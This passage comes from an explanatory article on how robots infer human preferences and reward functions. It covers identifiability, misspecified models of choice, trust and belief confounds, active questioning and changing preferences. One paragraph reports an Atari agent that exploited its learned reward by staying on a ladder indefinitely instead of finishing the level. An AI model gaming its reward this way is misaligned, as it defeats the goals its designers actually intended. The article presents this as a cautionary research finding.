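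This works because Cao and colleagues' reward functions depend only on the current state and action. If the 90 points instead depended on actually arriving at the bridge, changing the roads would not help, because such shaping preserves the best policies in every environment with the same discount factor. The environments must also differ enough. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives a condition under which two environments still leave several reward functions possible. Even when the answer is unique in principle, using two very similar environments can turn small errors in the estimated choice probabilities into large errors in the reward.

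Cao and colleagues show that if a task ends at a known time, the way a person's choices change as the end approaches can determine the reward without a second environment. This requires that the per-step reward function stays the same throughout the task, the final reward is known, the person could reach every state, and their actions lead to sufficiently varied paths.

### Can a robot learn someone's preferences and their irrationality together?

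So far we have assumed that the robot knows how the person turns rewards into choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The robot observes only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

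Without an assumption about how people's choices follow from their rewards, any reward function can explain any behaviour. Suppose a searcher always sends the armoured robot when the threat chance is above 0.43. They may have a health weight of 0.7 and choose perfectly. They may want to lose as much health and time as possible, but always pick the worst option by their own standard. They may also want nothing and follow the rule out of habit. Under the noisy-rational formula, the second explanation fits as well as the first, because changing the sign of both the reward and the rationality coefficient leaves every probability the same.

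Unlike the ambiguities above, this one can remain no matter how many environments the robot sees. It also leaves the robot with no safe policy. Whatever the robot does, some reward function consistent with the person's behaviour makes its regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) at least half the worst possible regret.

Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's choices doesn't rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any such program can also produce the person's policy if it takes the short extra step of running the planner on the reward function. A few more lines turn that policy into an absurd explanation, such as a planner that ignores its reward function and always outputs the policy. The absurd explanation is therefore almost as short as the shortest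 explanation of any kind. Turning a sensible explanation into its opposite takes only two minus signs, so comparing their lengths doesn't separate those either.

They also argue that the sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. For example, anchoring is when irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for something. In one experiment it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of the buyers' preferences would have to include that difference. People also disagree, across and within cultures, about what counts as rational. This part of the argument is informal because nobody has precisely defined a sensible explanation, but the result about minus signs doesn't depend on it.

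Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a robot needs what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely, or what counts as roughly rational, that don't come from observation. People judge each other's preferences and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions. A robot in the search mission assumes, for example, that the rationality coefficient is positive, which rules out a searcher who wants to get hurt, and that people dislike injuries and delays. The theorem rules out learning without any assumptions, but it doesn't show that these assumptions are bad.

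One way to weaken the assumptions is to start with a planner close to noisy rationality and let data adjust it. Armstrong and Mindermann call an early attempt at this promising. Another way is to learn the planner from tasks where the reward is already known. In the search mission, researchers could tell participants to use a health weight of 0.7, record how their choices differ from the best ones, and use that pattern to interpret people whose weights are unknown. Instead of assuming that people are noisy-rational, this method assumes that they make the same mistakes when pursuing their own goals as when pursuing assigned ones. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Shah and colleagues (2019) tested learning the model of behaviour and the reward in separate steps and found significant practical difficulties.

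A third approach treats apparent biases as sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time and computing power. If that were right, a robot could derive the planner from those limits. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that anyone could do this in practice, and say that doing so would require human goals to be roughly the same as evolution's.

### Which errors in the model are tolerable?

Every model of human choice is wrong to some degree, so it matters how much a given error affects the result. Skalse and Abate study this question assuming unlimited data. A robot infers a reward function by fitting its assumed model to the choices of a person who follows a different one. The error is tolerable if the inferred reward function still leads to the right decisions.

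Two of their theorems concern a robot that assumes noisy-rational choice.

- To rank all policies correctly, the robot can be wrong about the rationality coefficient and about nothing else.
- To find only the best policies, it can be wrong about much more. It is enough that in every state the person takes each action at least occasionally and takes the best actions most often.

The second condition allows for many patterns of error. People could make mistakes at different rates in different situations, or make certain mistakes more often than the lost reward would suggest. If a robot assumes that people are perfectly rational, its model doesn't allow for any errors.

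A wrong rationality coefficient is harmless in the theorem because the learned reward can grow or shrink to compensate. In the search mission, it distorts the inferred weights because they must add up to 1 and the penalties are fixed. Suppose a searcher has a health weight of 0.8 and a rationality coefficient of 0.5, but the robot assumes a coefficient of 1. From sites with a threat chance of 0.9, the robot would infer a health weight of 0.66, because the searcher goes in unprotected more often than a coefficient of 1 would predict for a weight of 0.8. From sites with a threat chance of 0.1, it would infer 0.85. The errors partly cancel if the mission contains both kinds of site, but the final estimate depends on the mixture. Estimating the coefficient along with the weight avoids this problem.

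Errors about the discount factor or the transition probabilities are more serious. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 (they rank all policies the same way) to 1 (they are opposites). They prove that with even a tiny error in either quantity, the distance can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5, which they consider very large. The bridge example shows how this can happen. With a potential of 100, changing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.8 creates a gain of 10 points per visit. A smaller change creates a smaller gain, but a larger potential can make up for it, and the person's choices don't limit how large the potential can be.

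This matters in practice because researchers often pick the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. There is also a lot of evidence that no single factor fits people well. People tend to discount hyperbolically, meaning steeply over short delays and less and less over further delays.

The theorems describe the worst case, however. They show that a small error can do great damage, but not how often it does. For example, Skalse and Abate also prove that no continuous model of choice tolerates arbitrary small changes in behaviour, but the proof relies on people whose preferences are very weak. Someone who barely prefers safety may send the armoured robot 50.1% of the time, and someone who barely prefers danger 49.9% of the time, so a slight error could reverse the inferred preference. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that such reward functions are unlikely, and that a designer could exclude them by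 setting a minimum size for the reward function.

Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues (2021) tested IRL with many models of bias from behavioural psychology. In their experiments, a wrong model could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors could shrink as the model became more accurate. Improving the model is therefore worthwhile even though no one can make it perfect.

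### Beliefs that look like values

In the search mission, a person's choices depend on the health weight $w$ and the threat chance they believe, $p$, only through the product $w(1+p)$. The robot doesn't observe that belief.

Suppose the drone reports a threat chance of 0.4. One searcher has a health weight of 0.8 and believes the report, so the product is 0.8 × (1 + 0.4) = 1.12. Another has a weight of 0.7 but thinks the drone misses some threats, so she puts the chance at 0.6. Her product is 0.7 × (1 + 0.6), which is also 1.12. Both send the armoured robot 77% of the time. If a robot assumes that everyone believes the drone's reports, it would infer a weight of 0.8 for both searchers.

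Visiting more sites may not expose the mistake. If the second searcher adds 0.2 to every report, the robot will infer a weight of 0.83 from their choices when the drone reports 0.1, 0.80 when it reports 0.4 and 0.78 when it reports 0.7. These estimates are close enough that the robot would have little reason to suspect a mistake. If the searcher instead reads 0.1 as 0.26, 0.4 as 0.6 and 0.7 as 0.94, all three estimates are exactly 0.8.

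That pattern can continue only up to a report of 0.75, which the searcher reads as certainty. Above it, a searcher with a weight of 0.7 can't become more alarmed, so their choices start to differ from those of a searcher with a weight of 0.8, but only slightly. At a report of 0.95, the first would send the armoured robot 98.2% of the time and the second 99.6%. A robot would need a couple of hundred such sites to tell them apart with any confidence, and a mission has only 40.

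The confusion does little harm if the robot only has to predict the searcher's choices with the same drone. It matters more if the robot adopts the inferred weight. If the drone is accurate and reports 0.3, an adaptive robot with an estimated weight of 0.8 would recommend the armoured robot, because 0.3 is above the threshold of 0.25. But the second searcher's own threshold is 0.43, so they would rather go in without the armoured robot if they knew the report was right. The recommendation would reflect their mistake about the drone instead of their priorities. The adaptive robot would also predict their choices badly once they learned to trust the drone.

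This is an example of Skalse and Abate's result about transition probabilities, since the robot is wrong about the odds the person used. Real searchers may use odds that differ from the drone's figure, for example because they remember the last few buildings.

### Trust that looks like agreement

A wrong estimate of trust also distorts the health weight that the robot infers, but only through accepted advice.

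Suppose a searcher has a health weight of 0.7, a trust of 0.6 and a rationality coefficient of 1, and visits a long series of sites, each with a 0.5 chance of a threat. Under Bhat and colleagues' trust-behaviour model, the searcher accepts 85% of recommendations to send the armoured robot and 75% of recommendations to go in without it. The table, calculated from the model's equations rather than experimental data, gives the weight that a robot would eventually infer from these rates if its estimate of trust never changed.

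| Robot's estimate of trust | Inferred weight if it always advises sending the armoured robot | Inferred weight if it always advises going in without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 (correct) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

A robot that underestimates how much the searcher trusts it will infer that they accepted its advice because they already wanted to do what it recommended. It then moves its estimate of their weights towards values that would justify the advice. For an adaptive robot, this error can become self-confirming. The robot recommends protection, the searcher complies, the estimated weight on protection rises, and the robot recommends protection more often.

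A robot that overestimates trust makes the opposite error. It expects few rejections, so it attributes the ones it sees to a strong preference against its advice. In the last row, the searcher rejects 25% of the recommendations to go in unprotected, but at a trust of 0.8 the model predicts at most 20%, even for someone who cares only about health, so the estimated health weight rises to its maximum.

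The first row describes a robot that ignores trust. When it advises going in unprotected, the searcher does so at three sites out of four, although by their own weights they would be better off using the armoured robot. Their best action is no longer the one they choose most often, so the condition in Skalse and Abate's more forgiving theorem fails. The robot infers a weight of 0.59 and so misjudges which action the searcher prefers, because someone with that weight would want protection only when the threat chance exceeds about 0.69.

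### Missing features and missing options

A person may also care about something the robot doesn't measure. Suppose the armoured robot frightens the residents, and a searcher with a health weight of 0.8 counts this as a loss of 2 points per deployment. This concern raises the threat chance above which the searcher wants the armoured robot from 0.25 to 0.5.

A robot that models only health and time can match the searcher's choice probabilities exactly at every threat chance, using a health weight of 0.67 and a rationality coefficient of 1.2. No test on data from this town could therefore reveal that a feature is missing. The mistake appears only when the residents leave. The searcher then wants protection at a threat chance of 0.3, but the robot still predicts that the searcher will refuse it.

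The error is invisible because frightening the residents always goes together with using the armoured robot. If some buildings were empty, the searcher would behave differently in those than in occupied ones, and the robot would see choices that its two features couldn't explain. It might still attribute those choices to noise and lower the rationality coefficient.

The advising robot can also misread a choice when it is wrong about which options the person had. Suppose the armoured robot has broken down, so the searcher has to enter a building with a threat chance of 0.9 without it. If the adviser recommended protection and doesn't know about the breakdown, it records a refusal. In the earlier example with four candidate weights, one such refusal lowered its estimate from 0.60 to 0.38. The adviser treats the searcher's action as strong evidence that they care little about getting hurt, even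 though the action contains no information about their weights.

Skalse and Abate report that Freedman and colleagues (2020) found that assuming the wrong set of options is catastrophic in some cases. This may be because mistakes that lose a lot of reward are extremely unlikely under the noisy-rational model, so when someone appears to make one, the robot sharply revises its estimate of their reward instead of concluding that they slipped.

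### Means that look like ends

People often choose something because of what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. If she enjoys vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and picks them only for her health, it should look for a healthier kind of ice cream.

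In the search mission, a searcher may protect their health at the early sites because they will need it at the later ones. Bhat and colleagues' model assumes that people who ignore advice consider only the reward at the current site, so the robot would infer a high health weight. At the last site, the searcher has no further use for their health and may rush in while the robot still recommends protection. Cao and colleagues' result about deadlines relies on this kind of change in behaviour near the end, but the robot can't learn from the change unless it models people as planning ahead.

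Marklund and colleagues show that even a slight confusion of means and ends can have severe consequences. Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which has a reward of 0. From there it can try to move to an intermediate state with a reward of −1, but each attempt has only a small probability of success. The intermediate state leads to the goal, which has a large reward, and the goal leads straight back to the common state. The agent can also stay in the common state or the intermediate one.

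Suppose the goal is worth 20 and an attempt to leave the common state succeeds once in 15 tries. An agent that always moves on earns about 1.12 per step on average. Now suppose a learned reward function is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 1.5 instead of −1, because people value getting there. Under this function, staying in the intermediate state earns 1.5 per step, while continuing to the goal earns only about 1.26, so the agent stays and never reaches the goal again. Under the true reward, it earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

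A reward function that mistakenly treats a means as an end resembles potential-based shaping, since both reward progress. But shaping also subtracts reward when the agent leaves a valuable state, which cancels the bonus for reaching it. Without that subtraction, the agent can keep collecting the bonus.

A standard learning method can produce this kind of reward function. Christiano and colleagues (2017) estimate rewards from people's comparisons between short clips of behaviour, and assume that people judge a clip by the rewards within it. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also consider how promising the situation is when the clip ends. They prove that if each clip shows a single step and the comparisons link all the states, the method estimates the value of each state, including everything it leads to, instead of its reward. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

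Ibarz and colleagues (2018) provide some evidence of the problem outside the three-state example. They trained an agent on Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to cross a ladder to get a key and finish the level. According to Marklund and colleagues, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely, because finishing the level would have ended the game and stopped the learned reward.

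Their proofs cover only the three-state example, and they expect learned rewards in realistic tasks will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value. They suggest the danger is greatest when the truly rewarding states are hard to revisit and some promising but unrewarding state is easy to stay in. The search mission doesn't fit this description well, because the searcher moves on after every building whatever the robot recommends. A robot that mistakes states that lead to reward for rewarding states would give bad advice at some sites, but it couldn't keep the searcher at any of them.

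## How can a robot improve its estimate and keep it current?

A robot can learn faster by asking questions, accepting corrections, or setting up situations where the person's choice will be revealing than by only watching whatever choices come up. Most of these signals fit the noisy-rational formula or something close to it, so the robot can combine them in one distribution over the weights. Keeping that distribution current is harder, because the usual Bayesian update assumes that the weights never change.

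### Choosing the most informative question

A robot can show a person two trajectories (complete courses of action) and ask which they prefer. The noisy-rational formula, applied to these two options, gives the likelihood of the person's answer.

Each question takes up the person's time, so the robot should ask the ones that teach it most. In *Active preference-based learning of reward functions*, Sadigh and colleagues (2017) chose questions whose answers should rule out the largest share of the possible weights, a rule that Park and Collins call volume removal. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) use a later rule from Bıyık and colleagues (2019) and choose the question expected to give the most information about the weights.

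Information here means a reduction in entropy, written $H$ and measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The robot starts with uncertainty $H(w)$ about the weights and would have $H(w\mid q)$ left after the answer $q$. It doesn't know the answer in advance, so it averages over the possible answers:

$$I(w;q)=H(w)-\mathbb{E}_q[H(w\mid q)]=H(q)-\mathbb{E}_w[H(q\mid w)].$$

The two expressions are equal because learning the answer would reduce the robot's uncertainty about the weights by as much, on average, as learning the weights would reduce its uncertainty about the answer. The right-hand expression is easier to compute, and it shows that a good question is one whose answer the robot is unsure of but would expect to be sure of if it knew the person's weights.

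In the second section's example of three routes across the town, suppose the searcher's health weight is equally likely to be 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and the rationality coefficient is 1. The robot can ask whether the searcher prefers the long way round to the middle route, or whether they prefer it to the short cut.

| | Long way or middle route? | Long way or short cut? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing the long way at a weight of 0.3 | 14% | 9% |
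| At 0.5 | 27% | 38% |
| At 0.7 | 45% | 79% |
| At 0.9 | 65% | 96% |
| Uncertainty about the answer | 0.96 bits | 0.99 bits |
| Average uncertainty if the weight were known | 0.84 bits | 0.60 bits |
| Expected information | 0.12 bits | 0.39 bits |

The robot should ask about the short cut because the answer would move its mean estimate further, from 0.60 to either 0.74 or 0.43. The answer to the other question would move it only to 0.71 or 0.53.

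The two answers are almost equally hard to predict, so unpredictability alone is a poor guide to which question the robot should ask. If the robot offered two routes with identical losses, the searcher would pick at random whatever their weights were, and the robot would learn nothing about those weights.

This calculation also requires the robot to know what each option would be like for the person. The assistive robot that Park and Collins simulate doesn't know this until the user has tried a setting and it has measured the outcome, such as the effort of walking. The robot may therefore be unable to reliably produce the comparison that would reveal the most about the user's preferences. Under their rule, the robot looks one trial ahead, considering what it might learn about both the user's body and their preferences. It then picks the setting expected to most reduce uncertainty about other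 comparisons whose results it can't yet predict.

With 30 simulated users and eight outcomes, the robot needed about 413 questions to reduce its error in predicting preferences to 10%. It needed 563 with the ordinary information rule and 958 with random questions. At two minutes per trial, 413 questions would take nearly 14 hours, which few real users would tolerate. But the test included many pairs of outcomes that the simulated users liked almost equally. For pairs with a clearer difference, about 50 questions were enough.

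A robot that learns a reward over outcomes, rather than just the user's favourite setting, can look for the best remaining setting without starting again if a safety rule or a new device rules out the favourite. Park and Collins tested this by restricting the available settings in 210 different ways, and their rule gave the best results of the three.

### What corrections reveal, and when

People often show a robot what they want by interrupting it. Bajcsy and colleagues (2017), in *Learning robot objectives from physical human interaction*, treat a push on a robot's arm as a purposeful action that carries information about the objective, not as a disturbance to resist. A simple way to use it is to move the weights in the direction of the change the person made:

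$$w_{\text{new}}=w+\alpha\,\big(\phi(\text{corrected})-\phi(\text{planned})\big),$$

where $\phi$ is the list of feature totals for a trajectory and $\alpha$ is a step size. This is the gradient from maximum-entropy IRL, with the corrected path as the observation and the robot's own plan in place of the average that the model predicts.

Suppose a robot guiding the searcher across the town uses a health weight of 0.3. It sets off along the short cut, and the searcher pulls it onto the middle route. This reduces health lost from 5 to 2 and raises time lost from 1 to 3. With a step size of 0.05, the weight on health lost goes from −0.30 to −0.45 and the weight on time lost from −0.70 to −0.60. After rescaling so that the sizes of the two weights add up to 1, the health weight is 0.43, which is just enough for the robot to choose the middle route by itself next time.

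The rule assumes that the person meant every part of the change. Someone who pushes a robot's arm away from a laptop may also tilt the mug it is holding, and the robot would infer that spilling coffee matters less than it had estimated. To avoid this, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) have the robot learn from corrections one feature at a time. That suits accidental side effects better than deliberate tradeoffs. When the searcher pulls the robot onto the middle route, they knowingly accept the extra delay, and a robot that updated only the weight on health would ignore that choice.

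A robot can also learn from when a person corrects it. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it picked up and placed objects. Their method turns each correction into a set of comparisons. It ranks the corrected motion above what the robot was about to do. It also ranks each moment leading up to the intervention slightly below the previous one, on the assumption that people watch a robot's behaviour get worse until they step in.

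The likelihood uses a bell curve in place of the exponential formula. If $V$ is the value that the person gives to a moment, then

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b)=\Theta\!\left(\frac{V(a)-V(b)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Theta$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma$ sets the amount of noise. With the study's value of 0.1 for $\sigma$, a difference of 0.1 in value gives an 84% chance of preferring the better moment.

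Used alone, comparisons from after the intervention worked best for inferring where the person wanted the object to go, while those from before it worked best for predicting when the person would step in. Their average error on timing was about 0.9 seconds, compared with about 1.2 seconds for comparisons from after the intervention. A model that used both kinds did well on both tasks, although not significantly better than the best single source on either. It worked about as well on people whose corrections it had not seen in training.

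Wang and Fitzgerald also found that a weighted sum of features was much worse at inferring the goal than a neural network that could combine the features freely. Methods that reduce a person's preferences to a few weights may therefore work poorly, at least when the features describe moments of a movement rather than final outcomes.

The study used recorded corrections and never fed the learned values back to a robot, so it doesn't show that people would need to correct a robot less if it used those values. The timing of a correction may also be ambiguous in the same way as accepted advice. A supervisor who trusts the robot may wait longer before intervening, and the model would count the delay as approval.

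### One formula for every kind of feedback

Jeon and colleagues' general version of noisy-rational choice covers comparisons and pushes alike, because it leaves open what the options are. If $C$ is the set of options, $\psi(c)$ is the robot behaviour that option $c$ stands for, and $R_w$ is the reward under the weights $w$, then

$$P(c\mid w)=\frac{\exp\big(\kappa\,\mathbb{E}[R_w(\psi(c))]\big)}{\sum_{c'\in C}\exp\big(\kappa\,\mathbb{E}[R_w(\psi(c'))]\big)}.$$

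To use a new kind of feedback, a designer has to specify what else the person could have done and what behaviour each option stands for.

| Feedback | The person's options | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every route they could take | That route |
| Comparison | The two routes on offer | That route |
| Push | Pushing in any direction, or not at all | The robot's planned route as the push would change it |
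| Switching off | Stopping the robot, or letting it continue | Staying put, or the rest of the plan |
| Instruction | Everything they might say | The routes that fit the words |

The robot's estimate depends on the routes available to the searcher as much as on the one they choose. Suppose the robot again gives the four candidate weights equal probability, with a mean of 0.60, and the searcher picks the middle route. If the only alternative was the long way round, the mean falls to 0.53, because the searcher accepted more injuries to save time. If the only alternative was the short cut, the mean rises to 0.67. If all three routes were open, the mean hardly changes.

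Every signal has a likelihood of the same form, so the robot can multiply the likelihoods. A demonstration might give a rough estimate of the weights, which a few comparisons could then refine. But the formula doesn't specify the rationality coefficient, and people may be much more reliable at picking between two routes than at steering a robot arm with seven joints. A robot that used the same coefficient for every signal would give clumsy demonstrations too much influence.

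### Asking about what the demonstrations left out

People's reliability can also vary between features within a single demonstration. Someone guiding a robot arm with a mug of coffee may concentrate on keeping it upright and pay no attention to how close it passes to a laptop. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own rationality coefficient $\beta_i$:

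$$P(\tau\mid w)\propto\exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i w_i\phi_i(\tau)\Big),$$

where $\tau$ is the demonstrated trajectory. If $\beta_i$ is zero, the demonstration reveals nothing about $w_i$. The robot can't tell from the movement alone whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't thinking about it.

Their robot looks for neglected features by checking how much each one varies. A person who keeps the mug away from the laptop does so at a similar distance each time, while someone who ignores the laptop passes it at varying distances. The robot compares each feature's variance with simulated demonstrations in which that feature did or didn't matter, and finds the set of neglected features that best fits the pattern. A language model first removes features irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then names what it is unsure about, for example the distance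 to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations.

In the user study, 12 participants moved a real robot arm by hand to give corrective demonstrations. They did this under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot carry out its current plan, and after hearing which feature it was unsure about. The outcome measure was the true reward of the trajectories the robot would choose, scaled so that the full range of possible rewards equals 1. This reward rose by 0.021 when participants heard which feature the robot was unsure about, but fell by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after they watched the robot.

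Most of that difference came from how the robot used the demonstrations. With the explanation, it assumed they were evidence mainly about the feature it had named. Without that assumption, the same demonstrations lowered the reward by 0.017. When the researchers applied the assumption in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation still matters, because without it the robot would have no good reason to assume what people were attending to. Participants who only watched the robot often misidentified its problem. But the explanation did not significantly change workload, and five people preferred hearing it, the same number as preferred watching the robot.

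In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker and colleagues have the robot ask the person to compare trajectories rather than give more demonstrations. They rebuild the prior before the first question. The new prior keeps what the demonstrations revealed about the features the person attended to, spreads probability evenly over the possible weights of the neglected features, and holds the weights of irrelevant features near zero. The information rule then automatically picks trajectories that differ in the neglected features. Without the rebuilt prior, the robot uses its early questions to undo false conclusions from the demonstrations.

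In simulations with 10 initial demonstrations, the corrected prior improved the reward by 13.0% on average after five questions. The paper's headline figure of 30.8% is the largest gap at any point. In a user study, 12 people answered 10 questions for each of two tasks under each condition. The corrected prior and the explanation each improved the learned reward (both p < 0.001), and they helped more together. The researchers told the robot which features were neglected, so the study tests the questions but not the robot's ability to find those features itself.

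In the simulations with one neglected feature, explanations that focused on a single feature helped at first, but the learned reward got worse as more answers came in. The robot learned that the named feature mattered, but not how much it mattered relative to the others. One participant was unsure how far to prioritise the named feature over the rest, and another liked balancing them. In the search mission, a searcher asked to think only about health would nearly always prefer the route with fewer injuries. The robot needs to know how much delay they would accept to avoid an injury, and it would learn little about that from these answers.

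### Actions and words that reveal a goal

A robot working alongside someone can learn without asking anything, by leaving them with a choice that will give their goal away. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, study a kitchen where a person and a robot take turns to cook one of 30 meals, and only the person knows which. Here the unknown is a whole goal instead of a set of weights, but the update is the same. If $\bar\pi_g(a)$ is the average probability of action $a$ over many ways of cooking meal $g$, the robot's belief becomes

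$$b_{\text{new}}(g)\propto\bar\pi_g(a)\,b(g).$$

A person's next action reveals the most when people cooking different meals would do different things. Ghose and colleagues call these situations critical decision points, and find them by adding up the differences between the action probabilities for every pair of meals. Suppose the person is making either a salad or a stew, and both need the same vegetables. If the robot puts vegetables in the pan, it may spoil a salad. If it fetches the last shared ingredient instead, the person has to add the kale to either the pan or the bowl, which reveals the meal. The robot influences which decision comes next without trying to change what the person wants.

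An even simpler option for the adviser in the search mission is to let the searcher decide before hearing the advice. For example, suppose a site has a threat chance of 0.5, the searcher's trust is 0.6, and the four candidate weights are the same as before. Under Bhat and colleagues' trust-behaviour model, the searcher's choice gives 0.59 bits of information about their weight if they make it without advice, but only 0.13 bits if the robot has recommended using the armoured robot and 0.15 if it has recommended going in without it. A choice made before advice therefore gives about four times as much information as one made after it, but the searcher doesn't benefit from the advice at that site unless they can change their mind.

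A person's words can narrow down their goal before they act. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) describes a person who might ask for a quick Italian dinner and start boiling water. A language model proposes meals that fit both the words and the actions, so the robot doesn't need a fixed list of meals. If the robot is still unsure, it can ask whether the person wants red or white sauce. It estimates the likelihood of each answer given each meal by having a language model score how well the two fit together. The robot picks the question that should leave the least uncertainty.

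Ghose and colleagues tested this in 967 simulated interactions averaging about 23 steps. A robot that used only actions made 11.8 mistakes per meal, and the better of two robots that used a language model and the person's stated preferences made 11.4. Combining actions and words reduced this to 4.9. Letting the robot also ask questions reduced it to 4.1 or 3.1, depending on the language model, and the robot needed only about two questions per meal. The only trials with real people were three with members of the research group who had not worked on the project.

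### When the person changes their mind

A robot that assumes fixed weights, as Bhat and colleagues' robots do, may not detect a change in them before the mission ends. Suppose it gives equal probability to health weights of 0.5 and 0.8, and every site has a 0.6 chance of a threat. A searcher choosing without advice would send the armoured robot 12% of the time if the weight were 0.5 and 94% of the time if it were 0.8.

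For the first 20 sites, the searcher goes in unprotected 18 times and sends the armoured robot twice. The robot is now practically certain that the weight is 0.5. Then an injury frightens the searcher and raises their weight to 0.8. Even if they send the armoured robot at every site from then on, the robot needs 22 such choices before it considers 0.8 more likely than 0.5, and the mission has only 20 sites left.

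One remedy is forgetting. Before each update, the robot raises its probabilities to a power $\lambda$ slightly below 1, which flattens the distribution:

$$b_{\text{new}}(w)\propto P(\text{choice}\mid w)\,b(w)^{\lambda}.$$

With $\lambda=0.8$, a choice made five sites ago counts for about a third as much as the latest one. The robot then needs about four choices, instead of 22, to switch its estimate to a weight of 0.8. But it effectively uses only the last five or so choices, which may be too few to tell a weight of 0.7 from one of 0.8 when the searcher hasn't changed.

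Another remedy is to model changes in the searcher's weights. If the robot assumes a chance $h$ that the searcher draws new weights from the prior $b_0$ at each site, it replaces $b(w)$ with $(1-h)\,b(w)+h\,b_0(w)$ before each update. No weight's probability can then get stuck at zero. With a 2% chance of change per site, the probability of the weight 0.8 rises to 8%, 43% and 86% over the first three times the searcher sends the armoured robot. If $h$ is too high, the robot will mistake a few slips for a change in weights.

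The robot can also keep its ordinary update and watch for surprises. A searcher with a weight of 0.5 would send the armoured robot three times in a row only about 0.2% of the time, so the robot could treat such a run as a sign of change and restart from its prior. In a 40-site mission, this rule would give a false alarm for roughly one unchanged searcher in twenty. The rule also can't identify what has changed. The searcher may have new priorities or may have stopped believing the drone, so asking them at that point would be a good use of a question.

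These examples follow from the equations, but the recent experiments provide little evidence about how well such methods work with people. Both kitchen studies by Ghose and colleagues assume that the person's goal stays the same throughout. Merker and colleagues gave participants the objectives in both of their studies. Park and Collins simulate changes in the user's body, but not in their preferences. As people get used to an assistive device, the same setting affects them differently, so the robot gives recent measurements more weight when it predicts outcomes. It learned a suitable forgetting rate for each simulated user and predicted late outcomes better than a robot that weighted all measurements equally. However, its model of the user's preferences still gives old and new answers equal weight.

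### The cost of learning

Every method for learning faster sacrifices some task performance. In the search mission, a 15-second question uses 1% of the time, as much as sending the armoured robot once. For a student with a stated health weight of 0.7, that lowers the Michigan performance score by 0.3 points. Protecting the soldier from a gunman they would otherwise have met raises the score by 3.2 points, after subtracting the points lost by deploying the robot. The question is therefore worth asking if it has at least a one in eleven chance of leading to one such decision. This may be easy to achieve early in the mission, when the answer can improve the advice at dozens of sites, but it probably isn't at the second-to-last site.

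The information rule scores a question by how many bits the answer should provide, not by whether it would improve the robot's decisions. With the simulation's penalties, searchers with health weights of 0.3 and 0.5 both prefer to go in unprotected at any site where the drone is less than certain of a threat. A question that separates these two weights can therefore be highly informative without ever changing the advice. Park and Collins mention an alternative by Myers and colleagues (2023), which selects questions by how much they should improve the robot's later actions.

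In their 2025 kitchen study, Ghose and colleagues set a threshold for interrupting a person with a question. The threshold is highest just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum. The robot asks when its uncertainty, as a fraction of the maximum possible for that number of meals, exceeds the threshold. Suppose the threshold starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 over four steps, and the robot gives one meal a probability of 70% and three others 10% each. Its uncertainty is 68% of the maximum, so it waits three steps before it asks again. The rule keeps the robot from asking too often, but it depends only on how unsure the robot is, not on how much the best available question would help. The system also needed 12 to 14 seconds of computing time per step on the real robot.

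Some informative questions are unsafe to act out. To ask whether someone minds a knife passing close to them, a robot would have to show them that movement. If it showed only safe options, it would never learn how strongly people object to the dangerous ones. Merker and colleagues avoided the danger by showing participants simulated movements.

A robot that acts mainly to learn can slow the team down more than one that asks. In simulations of the kitchen with 30 known meals, Ghose and colleagues compared their 2026 method with a robot that chose actions mainly to gain information, with a smaller bonus for helping. A meal takes about 19 steps without mistakes. The information-seeking robot added 7.0 steps because it often committed to a specific ingredient before it knew whether the meal needed it. The new method added 0.7 steps. It prefers actions that are useful for many meals, such as fetching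 a spoon, so it loses little when its guess is wrong. A version that ignored the history of the interaction added 9.5 steps, even though it also looked for critical decision points.

The simulated cooks always took a valid next step for their meal, and the robot had learned from 300,000 action sequences for the same 30 recipes. In a test with a real robot and one of the researchers as its partner, the method added one step for a smoothie and three for a parfait, while the alternatives added between seven and ten. A partner who improvises or fetches the wrong ingredient by accident would give the robot less reliable clues.

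## Whose weights should the robot act on?

Even if a robot knows the searcher's health weight exactly, it still needs a weight of its own to plan with. The designer can have it adopt the person's weight, keep a fixed one, or combine the two. This choice affects both the robot's advice and what it can gain by influencing the person.

### Adopt, keep or combine

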